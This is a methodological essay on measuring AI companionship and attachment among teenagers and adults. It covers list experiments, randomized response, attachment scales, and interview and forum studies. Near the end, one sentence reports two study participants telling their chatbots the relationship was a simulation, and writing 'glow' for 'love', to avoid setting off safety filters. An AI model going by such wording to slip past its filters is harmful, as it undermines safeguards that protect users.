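Pew's estimate that 12% of teenagers have turned to chatbots for emotional support could be too low, either because some teenagers didn't complete the survey or because some who did hid their use. Among 2,067 eligible families, 449 parents did not consent to contact with their child, 112 teenagers never started and 45 stopped partway. If these 606 teenagers were twice as likely as the others to have sought such support, the overall share would be about 15.5%, ignoring the survey's weights. If nobody was missing but three in ten of those who had sought support denied it, the true share would be about 17%. Pew's data can't show whether either happened. A researcher could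 find out more by sending some randomly chosen teenagers a private link to open on their own phones and comparing their answers with those of the other teenagers.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people report something embarrassing without saying so directly. Each respondent gives only a number:

1. The researcher divides the respondents into two groups at random.
2. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I ate breakfast today", "I have a pet" and "I have been abroad this year". They report how many are true, but not which ones.
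3. The second group sees the same three statements and a fourth, "I have a boyfriend, girlfriend or partner who is an AI". They also report only a number.
4. The researcher subtracts the first group's average from the second group's.

Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so any difference between their averages that isn't due to chance should come from the fourth statement. If the averages are 1.40 and 1.45, an estimated 5% of respondents have an AI partner. Nadia, who ate breakfast, has a pet and has an AI partner, can answer "3" without revealing that she has the partner.

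*Hidden Topics* (2026) sets out the method's two assumptions. Adding the sensitive statement must not change how people answer the others, and people must report their totals truthfully. The second assumption could fail if Nadia has also been abroad. Her honest answer would then be "4", which would reveal that the sensitive statement is true of her, so she may say "3". Researchers try to avoid this by choosing harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

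Joke answers still bias the estimate. A joker who always picks the highest number will answer "3" in the first group and "4" in the second, so if 3% of respondents do this, the estimate rises by three percentage points. People who pick a number at random average 1.5 in the first group and 2 in the second, so if another 4% do that, they add roughly two more points. Together, these answers would make a true 5% look like about 10%.

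### Why the sample has to be so large

The biggest practical problem is precision. Most of the variation in people's totals comes from breakfasts and pets, and the researcher is looking for a small difference underneath it. With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of *s*, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*s*²/*n* + *s*²/*n*).

With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is 0.124, or about 12 percentage points. An estimate of 5% would have a confidence interval from about −7% to 17%, which is too wide to be useful for a behaviour as rare as AI romance.

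Rearranging the formula gives the number of people needed in each group for a margin of *E*:

*n* = 2(1.96*s*/*E*)².

A margin of five points requires 3,073 people per group, or about 6,100 in all. Even then, if the true share were 5%, researchers would fail to distinguish it from zero about half the time. A margin of two points requires 19,208 people per group, or about 38,400 in all.

Measuring concealment is harder still. If 5% of teenagers have an AI partner and three in ten of them hide it, 3.5% will report one when asked directly. Detecting that 1.5-point difference takes about 68,000 people, even before allowing for the error in the direct question.

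Surveys of that size exist. Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described one to Kapoor, who writes for the university. It used an indirect method to ask more than 95,000 students at 20 US universities about cheating with AI, and at least 9% of the students who used AI reported cheating with it. No one has yet surveyed teenagers about AI companions on anything like that scale.

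Researchers can also combine a list experiment with a direct question, as in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013). They can accept every direct "yes" and use the list only to look for hidden cases among people who say "no", but this counts every joking "yes" as a real case. It also barely improves precision when the behaviour is rare. With 1,000 respondents, 3.5% of whom say "yes", the margin of error falls only from 12.4 points to about 12.2.

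### List experiments on AI use

There appears to be no published list experiment or randomized-response study of AI companionship. The nearest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026), asked people who take paid surveys on Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Of the 504 people asked directly, 11.3% said "yes". The other 1,996 took a double list experiment, in which everyone answers two lists and the sensitive statement appears in only one of them. Half the respondents see it in the first list and half in the second, so each list produces an estimate, and the researchers average the two.

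The estimate was 14.2%, with a confidence interval from 9.7% to 18.7%. The difference from the direct question could easily be due to chance. But the experiment's margin of error was only 4.5 points, whereas a single list with a standard deviation of 1 would have had a margin of almost nine points with the same number of people. The team had tested its harmless statements in two pilots and made every respondent practise counting first. At the same level of precision per person, a study of AI romance would need about 10,000 respondents for a margin of two points, which would be expensive but not unreasonable.

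Sehgal and colleagues also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 other workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68% had used it on a study at least once. About 63% of the surveyed workers were weekly users. If the same share of them had used it on a study, the figure for all surveyed workers would be about 43%, even if none of the others had ever used AI on one. That is three times the estimate from the list.

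Embarrassment is only one possible reason for this. The 408 workers had each made more than 1,700 submissions on average, so many could have forgotten using ChatGPT once or twice. Some may not have thought that looking up a word counted as help. The researchers also used an AI classifier to read the chats, and with so many submissions per person, a few errors could wrongly label someone as having used ChatGPT on a study.

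A list experiment protects people who know the answer but don't want to give it. It doesn't correct for answers from people who have forgotten, or who would describe their behaviour differently. A teenager who calls her chatbot "just someone I talk to" will leave the statement about AI partners out of her count, just as she would tick "no" if asked directly.

Other list experiments on AI have measured student cheating. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) report almost three times as much cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates from a list experiment as from a direct question. In *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, Newton estimated from a modified list experiment that 22% of the students surveyed had cheated in 2023/24. These students may conceal more than Sehgal and colleagues' respondents,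 because universities punish cheating, while Sehgal and colleagues' question also covered uses of AI that a study allowed. An AI romance is usually embarrassing but breaks no rule, so researchers can't use either result to correct estimates of how many people have one.

A list experiment also estimates only the share of respondents who have an AI partner, without identifying them. To learn whether these people are lonelier, a researcher would have to compare estimates for lonely and less lonely respondents, each with an even wider margin of error than the estimate for the full sample.

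### Randomized response

Randomized response hides individual answers behind chance. Each teenager rolls a die where nobody else can see it and then answers the question "Do you have an AI partner?" according to the roll:

1. If the die shows 1, say "yes" whatever the truth is.
2. If it shows 6, say "no" whatever the truth is.
3. If it shows anything from 2 to 5, answer truthfully.

Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession or a 1. But the researcher knows how often each number should come up, so if *p* is the true share, the share of "yes" answers should be

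*y* = 1/6 + (2/3)*p*,

which gives *p* = 1.5(*y* − 1/6). Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers say "yes". About 167 of them were following the die. The other 33 came from the roughly 667 who had to answer truthfully, and 33 out of 667 is 5%.

This is far more precise than a simple list experiment, though less so than a direct question. For a true share of 5%, the figures are:

| Method | 95% margin with 1,000 respondents | Respondents needed for a margin of two points |
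|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.4 points | About 460 |
| Randomized response with a die | 3.7 points | About 3,500 |
| List experiment with a standard deviation of 1 | 12.4 points | About 38,400 |

The direct question looks best only because the table does not account for lying. Randomized response is also flawed, because it requires some people to say something embarrassing and untrue. A boy who has never used a companion app may roll a 1 and still refuse to say he has an AI partner. If 17 of the 167 teenagers who must say "yes" because of their roll refuse to, the estimate falls from 5% to about 2.5%.

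Respondents also have to understand the procedure and trust it. A virtual die on the survey's own website would do little to reassure Nadia, who might suspect that the site records the roll. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that remedies for this bias can backfire by confusing people or making a question seem more sensitive. A teenager who has to roll a die before answering may well conclude that the true answer is shameful. Imas adds that randomization works better against fear of other people's reactions than against private shame. It can't help someone who doesn't want to admit the relationship even to herself.

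### Asking about other people

People may also be more willing to report what others do. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2025) asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60% said they used it themselves, while the figure for peers was about 90%. The researchers then asked other students to explain the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 98 undergraduates took part in this second survey, and some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone. Ling and colleagues concluded that social desirability bias was a key reason for the gap, and Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90%.

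Other surveys have found similar gaps. Packback, a company that sells teaching software, reported that about a quarter of students said they often or always used AI to summarise books and articles, and that three times as many said their peers did.

The gap between 60% and 90% is not a reliable measure of concealment, however. University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* argues that the two figures should match on average, because respondents and their peers belong to the same population. But the Hechinger Report describes the 90% as the share who believed that the *average* student used AI. Suppose 60% of students use AI and everyone answers honestly. Then 60% will say that they use it, but every respondent could correctly say that the average student does. With that wording, honest answers could produce a gap of 30 points, or even 40.

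The answers about frequency are better evidence. Imas says the median answer for peers' use was four to five days a week, while the most common answer for students' own use was zero to one. Students may have played down their own use, but they may also have overestimated everyone else's, as they often do with drinking and casual sex. They see ChatGPT open on laptops in lectures and don't notice the students who aren't using it. One respondent in the second survey gave this explanation. The others mentioned shame, which shows that they found concealment plausible but doesn't show how many of their classmates had lied. Imas acknowledges that only records of what students do on their computers could show which explanation is right.

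With AI companions, the error would probably go the other way, because people can't see what their friends do in private. In the YouGov survey, 6% of Americans said they had used AI for therapy, and 7% said they knew someone else who had. If each person knew the habits of ten others, and users were spread evenly, about 46% should have known someone. We would expect the reported 7% if each person knew the habits of only about one other person. CDT's question about "you or a friend" also depends on people knowing their friends' habits.

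Applying the Chicago method to AI romance could therefore make honest answers look false. If 5% of teenagers had an AI partner and all of them said so, hardly anyone would say that the average teenager had one, so the figure for peers would be close to zero. A researcher who treated the gap between the two figures as a measure of dishonesty would wrongly conclude that the 5% were boasting.

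## Building and testing scales of attachment to AI

A list experiment can estimate how many people have an AI partner, but not how attached any of them are. Psychologists usually measure the strength of a feeling with a scale, a set of questions whose answers they combine into one score. Using several questions means that misreading one has less effect on the score. It doesn't help when a teenager answers all of them as a character in a story, because the same error affects every answer.

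### How researchers make a scale

1. **Write the items.** Researchers define what they want to measure, write more statements than they need and ask experts which ones to drop. Respondents usually rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).
2. **Find the items that go together.** Suppose people who agree with "I would miss my companion" also tend to agree with "I go to my companion when I'm upset", but are no more likely than others to agree with "My companion helps me work faster". Factor analysis would then link the first two items to one factor, an unobserved quantity that could explain why their answers rise and fall together. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. Researchers drop items that load weakly, or that load strongly on two factors, and then test the remaining items on new people.
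3. **Check reliability.** Reliability is the consistency of the answers. The most common measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, its standardised form is α = *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Five items that correlate at 0.5 have an alpha of 0.83, and ten such items have an alpha of 0.91. Researchers usually want at least 0.7.
4. **Test validity.** Scores should agree with related measures, differ between groups that ought to differ, and predict later outcomes, such as grief when a service closes.

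### The machine companionship scale

In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) took a new scale through most of these steps. Banks defines machine companionship as a coordinated connection between a human and a machine that develops over time, feels positive and has value for its own sake. Banks and a second scholar wrote 54 statements, drawing on earlier research and online discussions among companion users. Banks kept 44 after four experts reviewed them. Each statement completed the sentence "My connection with [Name] ...", with the companion's name filled in.

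Banks also dropped the reverse-coded items, which an attached person should disagree with, because they were not true opposites. Feeling alone, for example, isn't the opposite of being together. This is a fair point, but without these items, anyone who agrees with everything gets the highest possible score.

The first sample consisted of 467 adults, mostly from Prolific, with an average age of 38. About three-quarters named a general assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. Participants had to paste in two conversations with their companion, and Banks removed people who rushed, failed attention checks or didn't supply the chats. Jonah, who has no AI girlfriend, would have more trouble getting past these checks, but Amir, who has plenty of chats from his space romance, would not. At least one strange answer got through. The oldest companion was reported to be 533 months old, which would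 mean its owner created it in about 1981.

Banks kept only items that loaded at 0.60 or more on one factor and no more than 0.40 on any other. Twelve items remained, on two factors. Seven belong to a factor Banks calls eudaimonic exchange, the sense that the connection is fulfilling and improves the user. They include "makes me better" (loading 0.81) and "is fulfilling" (0.80). The other five belong to connective coordination, a sense of closeness and togetherness, and include "involves mutual care" (0.76) and "is a strong bond" (0.64).

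Loadings imply how strongly items should correlate. If we ignore small loadings on the other factor, two items on the same factor should correlate at roughly the product of their loadings, which is 0.65 for "makes me better" and "is fulfilling". For items on different factors, that product is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors, here 0.70, so "makes me better" and "involves mutual care" should correlate at about 0.43.

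Both factors were very reliable, with omegas of 0.93 and 0.92. Omega is similar to alpha but allows some items to be better indicators than others. Banks then gave the 12 items to 249 new people. Fit was good on one measure, the CFI (0.94), but the RMSEA was 0.098, and many researchers want it below 0.08.

The factors correlated at 0.77 in this second sample, so they may not be distinct. Banks kept both because a single factor fitted clearly worse, but the number of factors in a scale is partly a matter of judgement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose paper shares the title *The Rise of AI Companions* with the Elon report, faced a similar choice with a scale of how intensely people use chatbots. Two factors fitted slightly better, but the team kept one because the two were highly correlated and gave much the same results as one.

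Connective coordination worked much as a measure of closeness should. People who described their AI as a friend, sibling, partner or spouse averaged 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.2 among those who described it as something like an assistant or collaborator. Banks expected people with high scores on eudaimonic exchange to care less about the AI's usefulness, but they cared much more (standardised coefficient of 0.78). A programmer grateful to ChatGPT could easily agree that the connection is "collaborative" and "satisfying", so a high score on this factor is weak evidence of attachment.

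Banks did not test whether the scores predict later outcomes. Participants reported their loneliness in the same questionnaire. The weak link between loneliness and eudaimonic exchange in the first sample disappeared in the second.

### Five profiles of companion user

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) reanalysed the answers of the same 467 people. Of these, 193 had given their AI an intimate role such as friend or partner, 144 called it something like a therapist or mentor, 56 called it an acquaintance, and 40 called it an assistant or collaborator. The other 34 gave no role that fitted these categories.

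Sahandi and Banks used latent profile analysis, which treats a sample as a mixture of hidden groups. It estimates the size of each group, its average on each measure, and the probability that each person belongs to it. The measures were the two companionship factors, how much usefulness motivated participants, how much they thought the AI could feel, and how much they saw it as part of themselves. Six groups scored best on one statistical criterion, but Sahandi and Banks chose five because the sixth only split existing ones.

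| Profile | Share of sample | Connective coordination | Usefulness as a motive | Belief that the AI can feel | Relatedness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.9 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.3 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.5 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
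| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 2.6 |

Relatedness is the closeness and care people felt from interacting with the AI. The profiles explained 34% of the variation in relatedness, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Overlap between the questions makes the first figure less impressive, since people who have just agreed that a connection "involves mutual care" will probably also report feeling cared for. Because everyone answered only once, the study can't show whether companions made the bonded group less lonely or whether less lonely people form such bonds.

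The role people chose for their AI was a poor guide to how close they felt to it. In the objectified-utilitarian profile, 28% had chosen an intimate role, yet the profile's average score for seeing the AI as part of oneself was the lowest possible. In the intimate-bonded profile, about a third had not chosen an intimate role. A survey that counted only the words "friend" and "partner" would misclassify both groups.

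The intimate-bonded group contains only about 30 people, and they scored near the maximum on almost everything. They may have been agreeing with every statement, but then they should also have agreed that they were lonely, and this group was the least lonely of the five.

Sahandi and Banks conclude that deep companionship doesn't require people to think the AI has a mind, since even this group averaged only 3.9 out of 7 on whether it could feel. This fits Felix, who is attached to a girlfriend he knows is software. But an average of 3.9 could come from 30 people who are unsure, or from 15 like Felix and 15 like Maya, who is certain she is loved. The group could also include a few people like Amir, who answered in character.

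### Items borrowed from human relationships

Many other scales reuse questions written about human relationships. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They took attachment items from a scale for adult relationships and self-disclosure items from a 1976 scale of how much people reveal to each other. The item "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me" came from a scale of how unique people consider their romantic partners.

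The original scale didn't need to separate real life from fiction, because a woman who says her husband is irreplaceable clearly means in real life. Amir could agree that his space captain is irreplaceable because the plot would collapse without her, yet drop the role-play for another hobby next week. The disclosure items have the same flaw, since he could count secrets that his character has told the captain.

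Hwang and colleagues' second study gives another reason to doubt such items. They built a plain chatbot, Study Bot, and 110 of the same users began four weeks of weekly conversations with it. After one conversation, the average attachment score for Study Bot was 4.6 out of 7, close to the 4.8 that users had given their own companions. It fell to 4.2 in the second week and was back at 4.7 by the fourth.

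Hwang and colleagues see this as evidence that companionship can develop quickly and that people carry feelings over from one chatbot to another. But one conversation is hardly enough to form a bond with a particular chatbot, so the attachment items may instead have measured a general readiness to find chatbots comforting. Dropouts may also partly explain why some scores recovered, because less engaged participants were more likely to leave and only 84 remained in the fourth week.

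The "irreplaceable" group of items did better. Study Bot scored 3.2 after the first conversation and 3.4 after the last, compared with 4.0 for users' own companions. People also continued to expect less distress at having to stop using Study Bot, and until the end of the study they told it less intimate things. These items can therefore distinguish an established companion from a new chatbot, but this doesn't show that they can distinguish Felix from Amir, who both have established companions.

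Scales of attachment style measure something different again. Yang and Oshio (2025), in *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, created the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS) from items about people and pets, along with some new ones. It has two dimensions. Attachment anxiety is a need for emotional reassurance from AI and a fear of inadequate responses, and avoidance is discomfort with closeness to it. They tried out the scale on 63 Chinese adults before a main study of 265 people, according to Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?*

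Yang and Oshio themselves warn that it may be hasty to assume people are attached to AI, since a chatbot can't choose to abandon anyone. An attachment style also doesn't show whether a bond exists. Someone who uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets may prefer to keep an emotional distance from it, and so score high on avoidance even though she isn't avoiding a closeness she wants. *Beyond Overlap* quotes one EHARS item, "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection." Amir might do this just to improve the captain's dialogue when it is too wooden.

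Some researchers start from users' own accounts instead. For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 Chinese adults who used AI emotionally, 35 of whom described it as a romantic partner. They used the interviews to develop an inventory, which they tested on 673 users. Its 20 items form four factors: emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy.

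Emotional realism means experiencing the AI as caring or sincere, even while knowing that it is artificial. It is more relevant to telling sincere answers from jokes and role-play than anything in the borrowed scales. In the interviews, 21 people spoke of the AI as having its own consciousness and 14 acknowledged that it was a program. Chen and colleagues call this tension a "willing suspension of disbelief", a phrase more often used about novels and plays. A high score could therefore come from someone absorbed in a story as well as from someone who depends on the AI. Because the interviews covered only people with emotional relationships with AI, they couldn't show which items an unattached role-player would reject.

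*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) compared 101 frequent users of Replika with 101 of ChatGPT. Replika users reported far more love for their chatbot (6.6 compared with 2.4) and were more willing to confide in it, but they didn't trust its practical advice any more than ChatGPT users did. The measures evidently detect more than enthusiasm for AI, but they could still be detecting romantic role-play, which is presumably more common on Replika. Participants also ranked 16 possible roles for their chatbot, which included "partner" and "toy" but not "character in a story".

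### Role-players, minors and equal meaning

No one appears to have published a test of any of these scales on people known to be role-playing without attachment. Banks's and Hwang's samples could have included such people, since role-players have real chats to show, but neither study separated them from other users.

Minors are also largely missing from this research. Banks studied adults, as did Hwang and colleagues, Yang and Oshio in their pilots, and Chen and colleagues in their interviews. One exception is *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, which used an emotional dependence scale adapted for adolescents. The researchers replaced romantic partners with AI in the items and revised those that still sounded too romantic. Five experts rated the new wording highly for relevance and clarity, and the researchers tried it out before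 the survey. These steps help ensure that teenagers understand the items, but not that they answer them about their own lives.

Rewording a scale item to refer to AI instead of people can change what it measures. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* adapts a scale measuring support from "people online" to measure support from "AI chat tools", and cautions against treating the change as minor or the two versions as equivalent.

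To compare groups fairly, researchers need to show that a scale measures the same thing in each. They test whether the items form the same factors in each group, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether people with the same underlying level give the same average answers. *Development and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Scale* reports all three tests for a five-item measure of attitudes to mental health chatbots. The comparative fit index (CFI), which measures how well the model fits the data, did not fall at any step across genders or age groups.

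Banks reports no such test for the companionship scale, although the factor structure was consistent across types of chatbot. The third step matters most for role-play. If Amir is less attached than Felix but agrees just as strongly that his companion is irreplaceable, the item means something different to each of them. Comparing boys and girls would then be misleading if one group role-played more.

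### Why consistent answers may be insincere

Alpha, a measure of reliability, can't detect this problem because it depends only on whether answers to different items agree with one another. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* reports an alpha of 0.88 for items adapted from a scale of close relationships, among students who used AI for learning. Hwang and colleagues found an alpha of 0.97 for items on how irreplaceable Study Bot was, after a single conversation.

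Jokers can even make a scale look more reliable. Suppose sincere respondents average 2 out of 7 on each of five items, with a standard deviation of 1 and correlations of 0.3 between items. Cronbach's alpha is then 0.68. If jokers who answer 7 to every item make up 5% of the sample, the average correlation rises to 0.69 and alpha to 0.92.

Role-play has a similar effect. Suppose nobody in a sample is attached, but half answer 12 items in character and average 6, while the other half answer about their own lives and average 2. If each person's answers vary randomly around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1, alpha is 0.98, but the scale is measuring whether people answered in character.

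### Separating the story from the user's life

Researchers could write items in pairs, one about the story and one about the respondent's life:

| In the story | In my life |
|---|---|
| Nobody could replace [Name] for my character. | If I lost [Name], I would still be grieving a month later. |
| My character goes to [Name] when in trouble. | When something goes wrong in my own life, I want to talk to [Name]. |
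| My character and [Name] love each other. | Leaving aside any story, I love [Name]. |

People who don't write stories with a chatbot would skip the first column. Everyone could answer "I can't separate the two", which may be true of someone whose story has gradually become a relationship. Amir should score high in the first column and low in the second, and Felix high in both. Maya, who has no story, should score high in the second.

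The first item on the right mentions grief because disappointment is too common to be useful. De Freitas describes a study in which Replika users imagined losing their companion, a pet or another favourite thing, such as an app or a car. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion than by losing the other things, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, though less than a pet.

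The scale also needs an item that conflicts with the one on grief, such as "I could switch to a different chatbot tomorrow and not mind," though it doesn't have to be the exact opposite. Someone who strongly agrees with both is probably joking or not reading the items.

To test the items, interviewers who haven't seen the scores could sort companion users into three groups: role-players with no attachment, role-players who are attached, and attached users who don't role-play. If the items work, the two groups of role-players will have similar story scores, but the unattached group will have much lower life scores than the other two. Factor analysis should also separate the story items from the life items. Life scores should be better than story scores or an existing scale at predicting who is still grieving a month after a service closes.

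Suppose 1,000 companion users include 100 who are attached and 300 role-players who are not. If an existing scale classifies 80 of the attached users and 120 of the role-players as attached, its classification is correct for 40% of those 200 people. If the life items classify the same 80 attached users but only 30 of the role-players as attached, the classification is correct for about 73% of those 110 people. These figures depend on the interviewers having sorted people correctly, and someone like Nadia may hide her attachment from an interviewer too.

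## Interviewing users about play and attachment

When an answer is unclear, an interviewer can ask another question. Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* (2026), a yearly interview study funded by the UK's communications regulator, includes Willow, a 13-year-old who tried to explain what AI is. "It's a robot. No, it's a human that knows everything," she said, before deciding that "it is a robot obviously" and adding that people could still talk to it like a fellow human. A tick-box question would have recorded "robot" but not her hesitation, which may be the most accurate part of her answer.

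Interviews can also show what people mean by a word such as "love". One participant in *Large Language Lovers*, whose husband had asked them to end their relationship with an AI, told him they loved the companion, but "Not like I love you". Another was untroubled by the relationship "even knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back". On a survey, both might tick the same box as Maya, who is sure her AI girlfriend loves her.

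### Adults who say they have an AI partner

*Large Language Lovers* combines 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI (a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members), a survey of people in companion communities, and video interviews with 13 adults. All three sets of data were gathered in late 2025. Each interview lasted 60 to 80 minutes. Eleven of the 13 interviewees were women, and seven were aged 35 to 44.

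None of the interviewees had set out to find a partner. Three said their relationship grew out of practical tasks such as job applications, and four said theirs grew out of creative tasks such as writing and role-play. Some said the relationship began when the chatbot first called them "wife" or "husband". Answers to the survey question "Do you have an AI partner?" can't show that the chatbot used such a word first.

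Earlier studies focused on Replika and other products built for role-play. *Large Language Lovers* reports that these studies found people form strong bonds with such chatbots, mark relationship milestones, and suffer when an update changes the companion. But people often start using Replika for company, so these studies were less suited to showing how someone who wanted help with a job application ends up with an AI husband.

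The newer sample is a poor guide to less committed users. The survey required respondents to have been in a close relationship with a chatbot for at least two months, which rules out Leo, who downloaded his app three days ago, and probably Amir, who only writes a space romance. Moderators from the communities reviewed and approved the questions. The researchers removed the questions about how human the companion seemed from the versions they posted on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and one other forum, because of concerns about implying that AI is conscious. Working with the moderators probably made people more willing to take part, but the removed questions were the ones that could have distinguished Felix, who knows his girlfriend is software, from Maya.

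Forum posts have the opposite problem from secret relationships, because people write them for an audience. The researchers' collection included the forum's highest-scoring posts, the ones other members liked most. Interviewees also said that people often get attacked on Reddit for suggesting that an AI might be more than a machine. Someone like Maya may therefore learn to keep her belief to herself, even among people with AI partners.

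The researchers kept only 43 of 502 survey responses after cleaning. They treated naming a companion "ChatGPT" or "Grok" as one sign of spam, and those respondents' other answers supported this. But one of the 13 interviewees described their companion as the standard Claude model, so a researcher who applied the rule mechanically could throw out a sincere answer.

### Teenagers on three kinds of forum

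Much of the first-person evidence about teenagers comes from forums. Namvarpour and colleagues found posts that describe in detail how users' chatbot stories overlapped with their lives. One user found it easier to describe panic in a role-play scene than to explain it to someone directly. Another practised romantic conversations with a chatbot before telling a crush how they felt. A third sometimes couldn't tell whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat.

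However, the search method favoured such posts. The researchers scored posts from 260 forums by keyword, with extra points for combinations such as attachment and distress. They then instructed a language model to pick out quotations, giving priority to subjects such as dependence and loneliness. A cheerful post from Amir about his starship would have had little chance of being selected. The researchers also paraphrased the quotations they published to protect the writers. This was sensible, since some may have been minors, but it means readers can't check the original capital letters and emojis for irony. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), the same team had found that emotional support was the main reason teenagers gave for starting to use Character.AI, although some described it as a creative outlet.

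Posts on a different forum show much more playful use of the same app. For *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) observed Character.AI's official server on the chat platform Discord for eight months. They analysed 4,172 self-introductions, along with 148 posts by users who said they were under 18. At least 59% of the under-18s who introduced themselves had created a character. Many had a changing set of favourites instead of one companion, and one teenager's favourite was "whatever the latest show I'm watching is". Users insulted chatbots to see how they would reply, had soldiers from *Call of Duty* open a bakery, and complained that villains would not act evil. One user listed a character as "my boyfriend (as a joke)".

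The same community also made "comfort bots" for break-ups and exam nerves. One young user planned to talk to an "angst bot" because "I wanna cry at 2am cause I'm bored". A researcher could code that as distress, entertainment or both. Blake and colleagues warn that some research on harm appears to have mistaken playful trolling for distress. Their own evidence may understate distress, because the 148 posts came from channels for feature requests, feedback and stories about characters, where someone who was miserable without her chatbot would have had less reason to say so.

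Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, studied r/teenagers, a general forum, rather than one devoted to AI. A keyword search found that only 0.43% of posts from 2023 to 2025 were about AI, and 1.08% of those from the first seven months of 2026. Among the 11,083 posts that a language model could classify, the largest group (36.8%) concerned everyday and social uses, such as asking for advice about a date. Some posts described AI as if it were a person, such as one saying that ChatGPT "got mad at me", but Zhu cautions that such posts don't necessarily indicate attachment or a literal belief that AI is sentient. The model set aside another 1,241 posts because they gave too little context, but an interviewer could have asked the writers what they meant.

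### Amber's best friend

For Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* (2025), researchers interviewed 21 children in late 2024, collected diaries, screen-time data and screen recordings, and used this material to prompt most of the children in a second interview. One child, 12-year-old Amber, used Character.AI, which the researchers noticed in her screen-time screenshots.

Amber liked a character called "best friend" and said that "He was like my friend". She described a friendship set in an invented school day, where she would go up to him, say hi, and "maybe we went to a lesson together". But the game also gave her company. She had a history of being left out by her real friends, and she used the app when none of them were answering her messages.

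Amber recorded one chat to show the researchers. An anime character asked whether she was interested in men, women or both, and she sent a skull emoji and ended the conversation. The emoji can mean that something is hilarious or mortifying, and she might have replied differently if she hadn't been recording. She had chats with several other characters, including "Billionaire CEO", that the researchers did not see. During the study she also reposted a joke about deleting chat histories so that nobody could read them. A demonstration can only include what a child is willing to show, though none of this proves that Amber was hiding anything.

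Some children in the later round of interviews used ChatGPT for comedy. Suzy, 14, and her friends had it write an episode of the dating show *Love Island* starring themselves and boys from other classes. If a survey asked whether she had used AI for a romantic story, Suzy could truthfully answer yes, even though the story was meant to be funny.

Focus groups are another way to explore such uses. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) combined them with user testing and a survey, in which 35% of children who had used chatbots said that chatting with one feels like talking to a friend. A group discussion could help researchers find out what children mean by "like" and learn which jokes are going round. But researchers should ask about attachment elsewhere, because Jonah would have an audience in a group and Nadia would have another reason to say nothing.

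### An interview in five steps

A careless question can put words in a teenager's mouth. "When did you fall in love with him?" assumes that she did, and "You know it isn't real, don't you?" practically asks her to play the relationship down. It is better to use her own word for the chatbot and to ask about things that happened:

1. **The last time.** "Tell me about the last time you used it. What was going on just before?" People find it harder to exaggerate about one particular evening than about what they "usually" do, and the moments before may show whether the user wanted a story or some comfort.
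2. **A walk through the chat.** The user holds the phone and can skip anything. The interviewer asks whether each line is the user speaking or a character.
3. **What friends know.** A boy whose friends help him write the story is probably playing. Secrecy is harder to interpret, because people also hide embarrassing hobbies.
4. **If the app closed.** "What would you do that evening instead? What would be different a month later?"
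5. **Another interview.** The researcher asks the same questions some months later, before reminding the user of the earlier answers.

The interviewer should be careful about drawing conclusions from the chat alone. A romance in the chat may not have been the user's idea. Young people in the study by Blake and colleagues complained that chatbots kept turning stories about siblings into love stories. A user who says the relationship is pretend may not mean it. To avoid setting off safety filters, two participants in *Large Language Lovers* told their chatbots that they knew the relationship was a simulation, and one of them also wrote "glow" instead of "love".

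Suppose an interviewer asks Nadia what she uses her chatbot for. "It's just for a laugh," she says. "I get him to be rude about my teachers." When the interviewer asks about the last time, she says it was yesterday, when the chatbot called her maths teacher a damp sock. The interviewer asks if she could scroll up to the start of that conversation. "It starts with me saying I'd had a horrible day," she says. "I always tell him first. Then he does the teachers, because it cheers me up."

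Her first answer was true but misleading, and an interviewer who stopped after her second would have classified her as a playful user. Later answers can also reveal play in a user who first sounded sincere. Amir might begin by saying that he has a girlfriend and mention only in his third answer that she commands a starship, which would suggest that he is role-playing.

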